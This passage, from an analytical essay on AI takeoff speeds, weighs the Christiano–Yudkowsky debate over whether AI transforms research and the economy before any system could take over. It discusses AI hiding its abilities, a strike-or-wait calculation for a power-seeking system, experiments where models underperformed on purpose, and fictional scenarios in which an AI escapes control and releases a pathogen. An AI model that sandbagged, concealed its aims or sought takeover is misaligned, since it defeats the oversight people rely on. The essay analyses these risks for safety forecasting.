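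This does not necessarily slow down research. An AI can build on a theorem that no person understands if the theorem is true, and four other papers in the October release cite the result on the zeta function. But errors spread the same way, as the three withdrawn papers showed. If scientists insist on understanding each step before relying on it, they become the bottleneck. If they don't, they have to trust the AI and the software that checks it. Christiano's point about verification holds for whether a proof is valid, but is much weaker for whether humans will know what to do with it.

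The results have had little practical use so far. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. On 24 November OpenAI claimed to have found the exact theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices, an operation AI uses constantly. The Russian technology site iXBT points out in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that the paper offers no faster algorithm and will not speed up any chip. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggested that such advances could accelerate medicine and engineering, which is possible, though a lack of mathematics has seldom delayed clinical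 trials.

Cryptography could be an exception. The codes that protect bank transfers and private messages depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a better algorithm could break them without any laboratory work. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he is virtually certain, based on several sources, that AI companies are holding back at least one major result in this area. He had not seen the details and is much less confident about what the result is. If he is right, one of the first practical products of faster mathematics could be a way to attack computer systems.

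### Whether a takeover needs the slow sciences

The takeover in Christiano's 2022 claim uses nanotechnology, which depends on the slow sciences. A hostile system could skip safety trials and building permits, but it would still need molecular machines to be built and tested, and it would need to find out why they failed. An AI able to shorten that process would also help developers working on medicines, batteries and ordinary machines, so they would probably have used weaker versions of it for years. If a takeover requires new physical technology, Christiano's order of events is likely.

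Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently general AI could avoid most of the slow steps. He argues from human evolution that there are ways to master "whole swaths of domains at once", and he expects an AI that builds a nanosystem to break away from the economic trend and not return to it. AlphaFold 2 gives him some support, because it replaced months of laboratory work with a calculation. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades. No such collection exists for molecular machines, so an AI would have to derive their behaviour from physics or do many of the experiments itself. Yudkowsky may be right that a superintelligence could derive it from physics, but no AI used in science so far has come close to doing so.

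A takeover might not need new physical technology. A system that relied on hacking, persuasion and seizing existing machines would mainly need to be good at programming, mathematics and understanding people. AI is improving fastest at the first two, and neither requires a laboratory. Such a system could appear while drug approvals and new materials were still following their old trends. That possibility is the "more boring" half of Christiano's either-or claim.

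AI has already transformed one science, mathematics, presumably before any system could take over. This is evidence for Christiano's view, which requires systems too weak to take over to do impressive research first. It counts less against Yudkowsky than it might seem to, because he predicted little visible effect on the world at large, and proofs have had almost none. A speed-up broad enough to include new medicines and machines will probably come before a takeover-capable system only if taking over also requires those slower sciences, or if the last steps towards such a system take many years.

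## Whether a system could take over before its abilities show

Even if AI improves smoothly, a system might become able to take over before people see AI's effects. The system might hide its abilities, its developer might keep it inside the company, or it might come from a line of research that few people follow. A takeover might also require so little ability that a system could manage one before AI has changed science or the economy much.

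### Hiding ability from developers

Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide only 95% of its acts would wait, that one able to hide all of them would strike, and that the two might appear within hours of each other. At an earlier stage, he says, a system would understand just enough to avoid doing anything its operators would notice and dislike, and he expects most operators to be pleased with it.

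An AI could suddenly go from seeming harmless to attempting a takeover, even if its abilities grow gradually. If a failed attempt would gain it nothing, it will strike once its chance of succeeding now exceeds its chance of eventually getting what it wants by waiting. For example, if waiting gives it a 60% chance and its chance of a successful takeover rises from 50% to 70% over a year, it will look harmless until the day the second chance passes 60%.

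The same calculation also gives a reason to expect warnings. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model may have little to gain by waiting. If *w* is only 2%, a 5% chance of success is worth taking, and AIs that attempt a takeover at those odds will fail 19 times for every success. People would probably see failed attempts first. But an AI that expects its successors to share its aims has less to lose by waiting.

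Yudkowsky doubts that smaller disasters always precede large ones, and gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. But terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people. Still, the response was tiny compared with the one in 2001, which supports his further point that people can react very differently to a small warning and a large disaster.

Christiano's main reply is disagreement 3 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He says Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems that avoid major technical work, or hide their abilities, because they are "lying in wait". But developers train a model by scoring its work and adjusting it towards whatever scores well. A model that holds back scores worse than a similar one that doesn't, so training should remove that tendency. Christiano concludes that before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, an earlier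 one will definitely have done something slightly less impressive.

He argues this without experimental evidence, and training may be less thorough than he assumes. When a model learns by trial and error, developers can reward only what it tries, so if it never makes a good attempt at a task, they have nothing to reinforce. They also score only the tasks they think of, so a model could have a dangerous ability that nobody has measured, even if it isn't hiding anything. A commenter under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* adds that training is far from a perfect optimiser. The commenter thinks that if hiding from training is possible at all, the cause would be an aim common to a large share of powerful systems.

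Experiments since 2024 give each side some support. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In some experiments, models deliberately did worse, even at simple arithmetic, after reading that a high score would lead developers to restrict them. But when researchers trained models to hide a skill unless the user gave a password, a few good demonstrations often restored the skill. The models in these experiments were far too weak to take over, and the researchers had mostly set up the situations to invite deception. The results show that a model can underperform on purpose, but they are much weaker evidence of how often one would do so unprompted, or of whether developers could recover a skill that a much stronger model was hiding.

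Even if hiding is easy, an AI that wanted power would gain little by seeming stupid, because its developers would replace it with a better one. It would do better to be useful, so that people copied it, trusted it and connected it to more systems. Christiano accepts something close to this in agreement 15 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he writes that at some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence over the world.

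An AI that hid its aims but worked hard would speed up research as much as an honest one. Hiding its aims is therefore more likely to reduce the warning people get than to change whether AI transforms science and the economy before any system could take over. It could change that order only if the AI also held back its research ability, which is the ability developers test most and have the most reason to train.

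Researchers might detect a hidden ability if a model's scores fall when it believes a good result will count against it, if its scores jump after very little extra training, or if it behaves differently when a test is disguised as ordinary work. In disagreement 16, Christiano says people can study this kind of deception in advance, and another commenter expects AI systems to try to deceive people before they are good at it. Both claims seem reasonable, since researchers have already caught some clumsy attempts in experiments. But a drop in observed attempts would be ambiguous, because models might have become either more honest or better at hiding.

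### Keeping the best model inside the company

Yudkowsky expects the dangerous system to be a research prototype, because prototypes are much more advanced than anything companies can sell at the time. He adds that the operators might keep quiet about an AI and wait if its abilities would attract unwelcome attention but were not yet strong enough to achieve the operators' goals.

Some delay between training and release is normal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model. When the company published its 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, outsiders could not yet test the model that had produced them. OpenAI had tried an internal model on research-level problems eight months earlier. Two cases from one company can't establish a typical delay, but a few months to a year seems plausible.

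At the recent rate of progress, releasing models six months late would not hide very much. Epoch's index has been rising by 14 to 16 points a year, so the delay would hide seven or eight points, a little under half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The same delay would hide far more if research accelerated. In Christiano's series of ever shorter doublings, a company with a constant six-month delay could go through every doubling after the second before customers saw a model from any of them.

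Whether this puts takeover first depends on how transformation is measured. A company has to use its best model for research to accelerate, so its own research would speed up before the dangerous system existed, but research across the whole field might not. Suppose one company does a quarter of the field's research and AI makes that company four times as fast, while its rivals continue at their old pace. The field then moves only 1.75 times as fast (0.75 + 0.25 × 4). The company would have to become five times as fast to double the field's pace by itself. It could therefore build a system capable of takeover before the field's pace doubled, and the economy might hardly have changed by then.

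This calculation treats the companies' work as separate, although rivals duplicate much of one another's research and learn from it. They would probably also find similar ways to use AI within months. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue, and secrets are hard to keep when employees change jobs. Christiano's argument from profit applies here too, but it weakens as AI gets better at research, because chips that speed up the next model may then be worth more to the company than chips that serve customers.

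The mathematics release shows that results can become public before the model does. OpenAI wanted credit for the proofs, so mathematicians felt the effect of a system they could not use. A company would be much less likely to publish results that could help an attacker. If Aaronson is right that AI companies are holding back a major result in cryptography, this is already happening. Outsiders would then have a reasonable picture of AI's harmless achievements but not of its dangerous abilities.

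The best evidence of this route would come from developers. They could report when they finish training each model, when they start using it internally, and what share of their computing power goes to their own research. They could also let outside evaluators test each model before internal use begins. Without such access, a growing delay before release, or a series of results that no public model can reproduce, would be reason to suspect that developers are keeping their best systems for internal use.

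### A line of research few people follow

Peter Thiel thinks innovation has slowed partly because people in rich countries have stopped believing there are any "secrets" left to find. If the route to powerful AI is one of these secrets, heavy investment in today's methods might miss it. Yudkowsky allows that the dangerous system could come from the methods attracting this investment, but in the history he knows, somebody usually had to depart a little from what popular forecasts predicted.

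Christiano replies that individual AI projects get huge gains from overlooked tricks all the time, but the best systems in a crowded field seldom do, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. Once companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, he thinks it is hard for anyone to get far ahead, though it could still happen. In disagreement 12 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he criticises Yudkowsky for expecting real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. So far the large industry has produced the strongest systems, which favours Christiano, but this would also be true if a small group were going to succeed later.

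Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like the brain, gives the most detailed account of how a small group might succeed. In a comment under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he distinguishes language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, from AI that builds its own model of the world and learns to act in it. He expects the second kind to be the dangerous one. He found it entirely plausible that this kind would go from attracting a very large share of the field's attention and investment to being able to destroy the world in a couple of years, and plausible that it would take no time at all. Ten years seemed too long to him. Another commenter replied that Christiano would probably not object to a couple of years, since Christiano also expects the last stage to be quick.

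By 2025 Byrnes was arguing more specifically that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses more or less the same learning method throughout, and that this method must be simple enough for our rather small genome to specify. Humans used it to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change in brain design. Nobody knows how the method works, but Byrnes guesses that once somebody does, a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI of human ability. He expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research after the first results that look relevant, and at most about two calendar years.

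He also explains why such an AI might attract little interest until very late. Language models became useful early because they could imitate human writing. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would look useless beside them for most of its development, so few people would invest in it. But whatever took it to human level would probably take it well beyond, as happened with AlphaZero.

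The estimate of 30 person-years matters because it affects how long people would have to use the weaker versions. A team of 15 would finish that much work in two years, and a laboratory with 500 suitable researchers could in principle do it in about three weeks. If the true figure were 3,000 person-years, the same laboratory would need six years, which would give people time to use the weaker versions. Byrnes bases his estimate, without any measurement, on his view that the method is simple and on his failure to think of an obstacle that would let an AI do impressive work but then delay its further progress for years.

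His critics doubt this, arguing that researchers would probably have incomplete versions of the method first, and that these should already be useful. They also point out that several rather different designs perform about as well as the transformer, which may mean that data and computing power matter more than any undiscovered trick. But it may equally mean that all these designs share a limit that a brain-like method would escape.

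Another critic says that if language models turn out to be a dead end, there is little reason to expect their replacement within ten years, since neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's method for decades. One reply is that experiments have become cheap. By a rough estimate, training an AI with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. The person who made this estimate thought cheap computing alone justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

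Byrnes expected language models to have a natural ceiling near existing human knowledge, but in 2026 AI proved theorems that no human had, which weakens that part of his case. The ceiling may still exist in fields where a computer can't check the answer. In his scenario, takeover comes before transformation only if the new method arrives before today's methods have transformed research. Today's methods have already transformed mathematics, but not AI research as a whole or the economy. If language models help people find the new method, AI research may speed up before anyone builds it.

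This route is closest to Yudkowsky's picture, because the world could look ordinary until a year or two before a takeover, or even less. It is also the hardest to monitor. Byrnes expects the important work to appear in papers about toy models by researchers who don't need a large data centre. The clearest sign would be a small, cheap system that learned an unfamiliar job from little practice and then kept improving without human examples. It would also be worth investigating if researchers in a minor field suddenly stopped publishing.

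### How much a takeover requires

If persuasion, hacking or making a pathogen is enough for a takeover, the system behind it could be far better than people at that one skill and unremarkable at most other work. A commenter under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* points out that the last system before the dangerous one may not seem close to dangerous, because nobody knows which ability will be enough.

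Christiano argues in disagreement 25 that superhuman research need not come after superhuman persuasion. A mind with a human mix of abilities would reach both at about the same time. But developers will train AI mainly for research, give it research tools, and have many copies of it work together. A single AI trying to win an argument would have none of those advantages. Christiano also suspects, very weakly, that AI is naturally better suited to research, because evolution did not prepare people for research as it did for dealing with one another.

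This is a fairly good argument about persuasion, although companies that train chatbots on people's ratings are also teaching them to please people. It is much weaker for hacking. Programming is a large part of AI research, so training an AI to do that research also helps it hack. Even then, the AI would probably be speeding up AI research by the time it was an exceptional hacker, though not necessarily the slower sciences or the economy.

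An AI that used a pathogen to kill people could still fail to take control, because it might depend on people to run its power stations and repair its computers. Christiano has also called human extinction through bioengineering extraordinarily hard, since it would take deliberate and competent malice and could fail in many ways. An AI could therefore become able to cause a catastrophe well before it could permanently disempower humanity.

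People would also resist a takeover. Christiano writes in disagreement 6 that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. He is discussing a company that uses its AI to impose a policy, but an AI acting for itself would face many of the same difficulties. But in agreement 11 he gives humanity very little chance of keeping meaningful control if "incredibly powerful" unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere. He presumably expects that such a system could get robots if it needed them.

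In 2021 Christiano described a slower kind of takeover to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. He imagined a world with perhaps 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. AI would do almost all the intellectual work and, unless people were very careful, would run most of the militaries that mattered. People might then gradually lose control, like a rich man whose orders achieve nothing and who can't find out why. If they tried to take the work back from the AI systems, they would have nobody else to give it to, and the systems could stop them.

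That kind of takeover requires a transformation first, since AI has to be doing most of the work. Christiano told Filan that his best guess for the gap between AI that had doubled human productivity and AI that had made human labour obsolete was one to five years. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance the gap would be only a month. Even then, the transformation would come first, but people would have almost no time to use what they had learned.

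Cotra and Lee debate self-sufficient AI, which could keep its own factories and power stations running without humans. If a takeover required such AI, growth would almost certainly accelerate first. Byrnes doubts that self-sufficiency would take long. He argues that if one gaming card can run a human-level AI, the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of such AIs, and they could rebuild an economy from a small start.

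Byrnes's argument depends on the same guess about the gaming card. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and an AI that needed one byte for each would take about 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming card. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 ceiling of about 100 million simulated workers was also lower. Byrnes could be right if a brain-like AI needs far fewer parameters than the brain has connections, but nobody has shown that it does.

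A takeover that needs armed robots falls between these positions. If Christiano is right that "killer robots everywhere" would follow research-only AI by less than a year, such a takeover would come less than a year later than one that doesn't need robots. Building that many robots so quickly would be a visible industrial boom, but the boom would be too short for world output to double over four years.

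The table gives rough judgements of how likely two transformations are to come before a takeover-capable system, depending on what a takeover requires.

| What a takeover requires | AI research at double pace comes first | A clear rise in world growth comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional persuasion or hacking, with people still running the machines | Probable | Unlikely |
| New physical technology, such as molecular machines | Very likely | About even |
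| Large numbers of armed robots | Very likely | Likely, though perhaps by only a few months |
| An economy that can run without people | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The requirement matters less for AI research than for growth, because most of the abilities on the list would also help improve AI. The main exception is persuasion, because a system that was a mediocre researcher could in principle gain control through the people who trusted it. It would then have to keep that control when better systems appeared.

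To judge whether a system could take over before AI transforms science and the economy, evaluators could compare tests of hacking and persuasion with measures of research speed. If the test scores rose quickly while research speed stayed flat, a dangerous system might be arriving before any transformation. Evaluators would also need to know how much money, computing power and machinery AI systems can direct without a person's approval, because a system that already had wide access to these would need less skill to take over than one that first had to obtain it.

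## Combining the estimates into a judgement of the order

Most published odds in this debate are for the doubling test, which compares two periods of growth. They are a reasonable place to start, but the test leaves out takeover, so these odds alone do not give the probability that AI will transform science and the economy before any system could take over.

### Published odds

In a 2018 essay, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%, meaning that output doubles in one year without having first doubled over four years. He repeated the figure in a comment written after AI Impacts had published its search for precedents, and added "maybe 10-20%" for the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines. The comment is unsigned in some copies, but its author mentions choosing the four-year threshold himself. He had believed that the threshold would break any historical precedent,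 but withdrew that claim after someone pointed him to AI Impacts' results. He still suspected that better data would make the prehistoric accelerations look less abrupt.

In the same comment he gave similar odds, 10–20% each, to several other strange futures, including one with no explosive growth and one in which a single dominant power halts growth before output ever doubles in four years. Neither of these two counts as a slow takeoff, yet other commenters summarised his view as 30% fast and 70% slow. He did not specify whether the 30% covers every possible future or assumes that explosive growth happens. If it covers every future, only about 30–50% is left for a slow takeoff. If it assumes explosive growth, the 70% stands.

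In late 2021 Kokotajlo put fast takeoff, in the intuitive sense, at about 70%, but said he was at more like 85% if the doubling test was the definition. He based the higher figure on Bensinger's explanation of why Yudkowsky would put the chance of the test being passed far below 30%. Bensinger split each of Yudkowsky's three conditions for a four-year doubling in two. The AI must be possible in time, and researchers must choose to build it. Businesses must see how to use it, and regulators must let them. It must not lead to superintelligence in under four years, and nobody may reach superintelligence by another route. Yudkowsky apparently replied "Affirmed", and he had already said much the same in Yudkowsky and Christiano.

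The chance that all six conditions hold depends heavily on how likely each one is. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 53%. At 80% it is 26%, and at 60% it is 5%. People who multiply such lists often forget to estimate each probability given the earlier conditions. If superintelligence is hard to build, the last two conditions probably both hold, and businesses and regulators also have longer to act. Bensinger recognized this, but said that from Yudkowsky's perspective the assumptions needed to get several conditions at once were either speculation or contrary to what we have already observed.

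| Whose view | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018, repeated in 2021 | Output fails the doubling test | About 30% |
| Christiano | 2020 or later | A world like the one Yudkowsky imagines | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2021 | Fast takeoff in the intuitive sense | About 70% |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2021 | Output fails the doubling test | About 85% |
| Yudkowsky, as Bensinger describes him | Late 2021 | Output passes the doubling test | Far below 30% |

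Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would put 5% on slow, 80% on fast and 15% on something else. Yudkowsky did not give these numbers himself.

Christiano has moved towards the others, raising the 30% to 40–50% in what is evidently his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. He has conceded much less on the reasons. In disagreement 10 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he thinks Yudkowsky's claims about takeoff speeds are probably wrong and finds his claims about hard thresholds "much more implausible".

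### The argument from short timelines

Kokotajlo also argued that anyone who expects the end within ten years should expect it to look more like Yudkowsky's picture. Ten years seemed to him too short for the AI industry to mature so far that nobody could quickly make the best models ten or a hundred times larger. It also seemed too short for output to double over four years first. So anyone confident in a slow takeoff has to either give short timelines a low probability or become less confident.

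Christiano largely agreed. If only ten years were left, he expected a "very fast" takeoff, with no time for "big broad impacts". His median estimate of its length was perhaps a year, and he thought it would very likely take more than two months. He still expected it to be much more gradual than Yudkowsky did. But he did not think the arguments for short timelines were strong enough to justify a probability of 20% or more within ten years.

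This makes his 30% depend on when he expects powerful AI. If ten-year timelines have a 20% chance of being right, and a fast takeoff is certain if they are, then the chance of a fast takeoff on longer timelines must be 12.5% to get 30% overall (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 30%). Raising the chance of ten-year timelines to 60%, with everything else unchanged, raises the overall chance of a fast takeoff to 65%. Someone could therefore accept all of Christiano's reasoning about gradual progress and still reach an estimate near Kokotajlo's, just by expecting powerful AI sooner.

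A LessWrong commenter, probably Kokotajlo, made this point again after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. He wrote that a slow takeoff requires businesses to use the systems that come before superintelligence widely enough, and for long enough, to double the economy, and that they won't have time if superintelligence is a few years away. Another commenter replied with a rough calculation based on Nvidia's market value, which found that the world would just meet the condition for a slow takeoff if the wealth that AI creates doubled or tripled each year, but not if it quadrupled. The second commenter warned that his arithmetic was probably wrong, but his boundary between tripling and quadrupling is close to the 3.2-fold growth that the substitution model gives.

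The 2021 argument is weaker now on whether someone could leap ahead by spending more. Computing power for training has been growing four to five times a year, so companies have already made the largest training runs about a thousand times larger, and such a leap should be harder than it was. The argument's point about growth still holds up. Some eight years after Christiano's essay, another commenter pointed out that the essay had imagined AI capable of producing 50% annual growth arriving years before AI capable of producing 100%. The commenter did not expect short timelines, but thought that anyone who did should call the coming takeoff fast, because the world is clearly not transformed yet.

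The argument would fail if a system capable of takeover appeared early and did nothing for a long time. Output could then double in four years while humans survived at the system's discretion, and that doubling would satisfy the test.

### A worked example

This illustrative example uses round numbers that other people could reasonably change. It starts at year 0, when AI has doubled the pace of AI research and keeps it doubled. A takeover-capable system follows after half a year, 3 years or 16 years. These gaps come from Davidson's slides, where they measure the time from AI that can do 20% of economic tasks to AI that can do them all, so using them here is an assumption.

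The deployment lag for science is two years, which is optimistic for medicine. After that, science outside AI and mathematics runs at double pace, measured by important, checked results. The lag for the economy is three years, after which world growth jumps from 3% to 19% a year and stays there. The first year of growth above 10% therefore ends in year 4, and the four-year doubling ends in year 7. The table shows how many years each transformation comes before the takeover-capable system, with a minus sign where the system comes first.

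| Transformation | Half-year gap | 3-year gap | 16-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research at double pace (year 0) | 0.5 | 3 | 16 |
| Other science at double pace (year 2) | −1.5 | 1 | 14 |
| A year of growth above 10% (year 4) | −3.5 | −1 | 12 |
| World output doubled in four years (year 7) | −6.5 | −4 | 9 |

With a 3-year gap, AI research is transformed before any system could take over, and other science may be too, with a year to spare. The economy is transformed four years too late. Even without the economic lag, a four-year doubling that starts in year 0 would end in year 4, which is still too late. It would finish in time only if it had begun at least a year before AI research reached double pace, and world growth in 2026 showed no sign of that.

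*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* also gives median doubling times for world output in Davidson's simulations, which allow a rough check. Output doubles in 21.1 years when full automation is ten years away, 8.4 years when it is five away, 2.4 years when it is two away and 0.7 years when it is one away. If these are the rates at each moment and growth changes smoothly between them, output completes its first four-year doubling between one and a half and two years before full automation. The first one-year doubling begins slightly before that, so the world narrowly fails Christiano's test.

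But Davidson's model includes no delay between developing an AI system and deploying it. With a two-year lag, the four-year doubling would end after full automation, by which time he thinks AI could very likely take over. His slides list "less chance for AI to transform the world before it poses x-risk" among the consequences of a faster takeoff. His model contains no sudden leap, so a takeoff can have this consequence without one.

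### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 3-year gap and changes one input at a time. In the original example, AI transforms other science one year before the system arrives, and the four-year doubling ends four years after it.

| Input | Range | Other science | Four-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after AI research doubles | 0.5 to 16 years | −1.5 to 14 | −6.5 to 9 |
| Deployment lag for science | 6 months to 10 years | 2.5 to −7 | No change |
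| Deployment lag for the economy | None to 10 years | No change | −1 to −11 |
| What a takeover requires | A year less than the 3-year gap, to ten years more | 0 to 11 | −5 to 6 |

The gap matters most, and the last row also changes it, because a takeover that needs robots and power stations takes longer to become possible. Only these two inputs can make the four-year doubling come before a system that could take over. The economic lag gets far more attention in the debate, but with a 3-year gap it affects only how late the doubling comes. The lag would matter more for the weaker test of a single year of growth above 10%, which would be met before such a system exists if the lag is under two years.

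For other science, the lag matters about as much as the gap. A lag of two years is plausible for fields that rely on computation, but ten years is more realistic for new medicines to come into use. A forecaster thinking of medicines will therefore answer no unless the gap is very long.

Concealment could also change the result. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ doubles every six months. It has reached 200 and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon, so it hides its strength for a year. If it also held back useful scientific work, a 3-year gap would leave people only two years in which to see science accelerate, and in this example the acceleration takes exactly two years to arrive.

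### From gaps to probabilities

Getting a probability requires a weight for each gap. The weights have to come from judgement, because Davidson's range is not a probability interval. They must also cover the case of no gap, in which a dangerous system arrives before AI has doubled the pace of AI research. That could happen through a neglected method, a single secretive company or an AI that is unusually good at manipulating people.

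The weights are 15% for no gap, 20% for half a year, 50% for 3 years and 15% for 16 years. The 50% reflects the one-to-three-year range from the estimates of AI research. There is little evidence about the shorter gap except other people's judgements. One LessWrong commenter gave about a 10% chance of a leap worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one before AI is far beyond humans. The 16-year case covers severe chip shortages, a deliberate slowdown, and takeovers that need a lot of physical industry.

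Each cell below gives the chance that a transformation is complete in time, assuming the gap at the head of its column. The 3-year column allows for uncertainty about the lags, so other science gets 40% there rather than 100%.

| Complete before a takeover-capable system | No gap (15%) | Half a year (20%) | 3 years (50%) | 16 years (15%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research at double pace | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
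| The same, at least a year before | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Other science at double pace | 0% | 5% | 40% | 90% | 35% |
| A year of world growth above 10% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 85% | 23% |
| World output doubled in four years | 0% | 0% | 3% | 65% | 11% |

The overall figure for the four-year doubling is 0.5 × 3% + 0.15 × 65%, or about 11%, and about 10 points of that come from the longest gap, 16 years. Moving 15 points of weight from the 3-year gap to the 16-year gap raises the figure to 21%. Assuming a much more responsive economy, so that the 3% becomes 10%, raises it only to 15%. So anyone who thinks output will probably double first needs a reason to expect a long gap, not just confidence that businesses will adopt AI quickly.

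The estimate for AI research is most sensitive to the chance of no gap. Raising that chance from 15% to 30%, and taking the difference from the 3-year case, lowers the chance of at least a year's lead from 65% to 50%. The same change hardly affects the estimate for output. Two people can therefore disagree about how much the question of neglected methods matters because one is thinking about research and the other about growth.

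None of these figures is accurate to within ten points. The ranking of the rows is more reliable, since most reasonable changes to the weights would not alter it.

### Two written scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, about twice as fast by the end of that year, and about fifty times as fast by September 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing, and a misaligned successor to these systems is running by the end of 2027 and advising the government soon afterwards. Takeover becomes possible at about that time, although the AI waits until 2030 to kill most people with biological weapons.

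By the end of 2027, AI research at the leading company has changed radically, but the economy has changed much less. AI companies' shares have soared and junior programmers struggle to find work, but explosive growth and new factories full of robots don't come until 2028 onwards. Public life is already in turmoil, with protests, a leaked memo, government oversight of the company and an arms race with China.

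The gap is about one year if it runs from doubled AI research to the end of 2027. The worked example would then put doubled AI research a year before the dangerous system's arrival, other science a year after it and the four-year doubling six years after it. This order matches *AI 2027*, but the lags after the system's arrival would be too long. In the story, the economy takes off within a year or two of that arrival, because superintelligent AI plans the factories and governments remove obstacles to building them. The mismatch would arise only after humans had lost the ability to prevent a takeover.

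*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, tells a shorter and stranger story. The company Galvanic runs a new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips overnight to attack famous unsolved maths problems. Sable finds a way to pursue aims its developers did not intend, gets copies of itself outside their control, and gathers money and human helpers. Later it releases an engineered disease. The survivors depend on AI for treatments and labour, so they give it more chips and robots, until it no longer needs people.

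When takeover becomes possible in this story, the world's research is moving at about its normal pace, GDP is on trend, and people use AI at work much as they did in 2025. The robots and the reorganised economy come later. The story therefore belongs in the "no gap" column, and it is strikingly close to Yudkowsky's 2021 picture, given the four years of rapid progress in between. It is meant as one way events might go. It has dated in one respect, because AI companies ran thousands of attempts on open mathematical problems in 2026, some of them successful, and no takeover followed.

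Both stories show that the method can describe what people on the pessimistic side of the debate expect, but they give very little reason to change the probabilities. Kokotajlo had been at 85% on the doubling test for more than three years when *AI 2027* came out, so a forecaster who treats Kokotajlo's odds and the scenario as separate support counts the same judgement twice. Detail also makes a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

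### Common mistakes

Kokotajlo's 2021 estimate rose from 70% to 85% only because he switched from the intuitive meaning of "fast" to the doubling test. Changes of definition can also cause larger shifts that are easy to miss. The second event in Christiano's test is a one-year doubling of output, which could come years after the first takeover-capable system, so his 30% for a fast takeoff does not imply a 70% chance that prosperity comes before danger. The 11% in the worked example does not directly contradict his 70%, because the two figures are about different pairs of events.

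One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay about GDP gave each outcome its own probability, which makes it clear that none of them is a forecast of the doubling test. The commenter gave about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual growth above 20% within ten years, about 80% that AI persuasion would become a mainstream concern or influence major political outcomes, and about 20% for extreme risks from power-seeking systems, mainly through hacking.

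Counting evidence twice is harder to avoid, because one piece of news can affect the calculation in several ways. The 2025 Olympiad medals were evidence that AI was improving faster than Christiano had expected. That shortens timelines, and shorter timelines raise the chance of a fast takeoff. He had also said that a gold medal would directly raise his probability of a hard takeoff. If the medals justify doubling the odds once, a 30% probability becomes 46%. A forecaster who doubles the odds again for the shorter timelines that the medals caused gets 63%, and the extra 17 points come from counting the medals twice.

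Near-trend economic growth barely helps to decide between Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's, because both expected it at this stage. If 3% growth in 2026 had a 95% chance on Christiano's view and a 99% chance on Yudkowsky's, the observation favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 1.04, which is too little to be worth recording. People on both sides still cite the ordinary look of the economy, some as confirmation that the world will look normal until it ends, and others as a sign that AI is overhyped and any danger is far off.

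Normal economic growth would be informative only once the economy had time to respond. If AI research ran at twice its usual pace for ten years while world growth stayed at 3% and no takeover-capable system was in sight, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about how quickly takeover follows, and Christiano about how much earlier systems change the economy.

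## What the order changes for safety

If AI transforms research before any system can take over, it might help people learn to control more powerful systems, and the visible changes might alarm governments and companies into acting. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though not unambiguously safer. Yudkowsky puts little value on either benefit. In 2021 he imagined AI doubling world output over four years before a dangerous system appeared, and commented: "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

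### Speeding up both kinds of research

In disagreement 7 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't make the problem go away, since if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI systems would. He claims that self-improvement need not quickly make AI lethal without progress in safety work, because AI will speed up that work too.

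Suppose that at today's pace, a system capable of takeover is six years of research away and a reliable way to align it is ten. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the system arrives in three years and the alignment method in five, which is still too late. Any equal speed-up leaves the order unchanged. To reverse it, AI would have to speed up alignment research about 1.7 times as much as research on the system itself. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the outcome would depend partly on how hard alignment is and on whether AI companies shift their effort to it.

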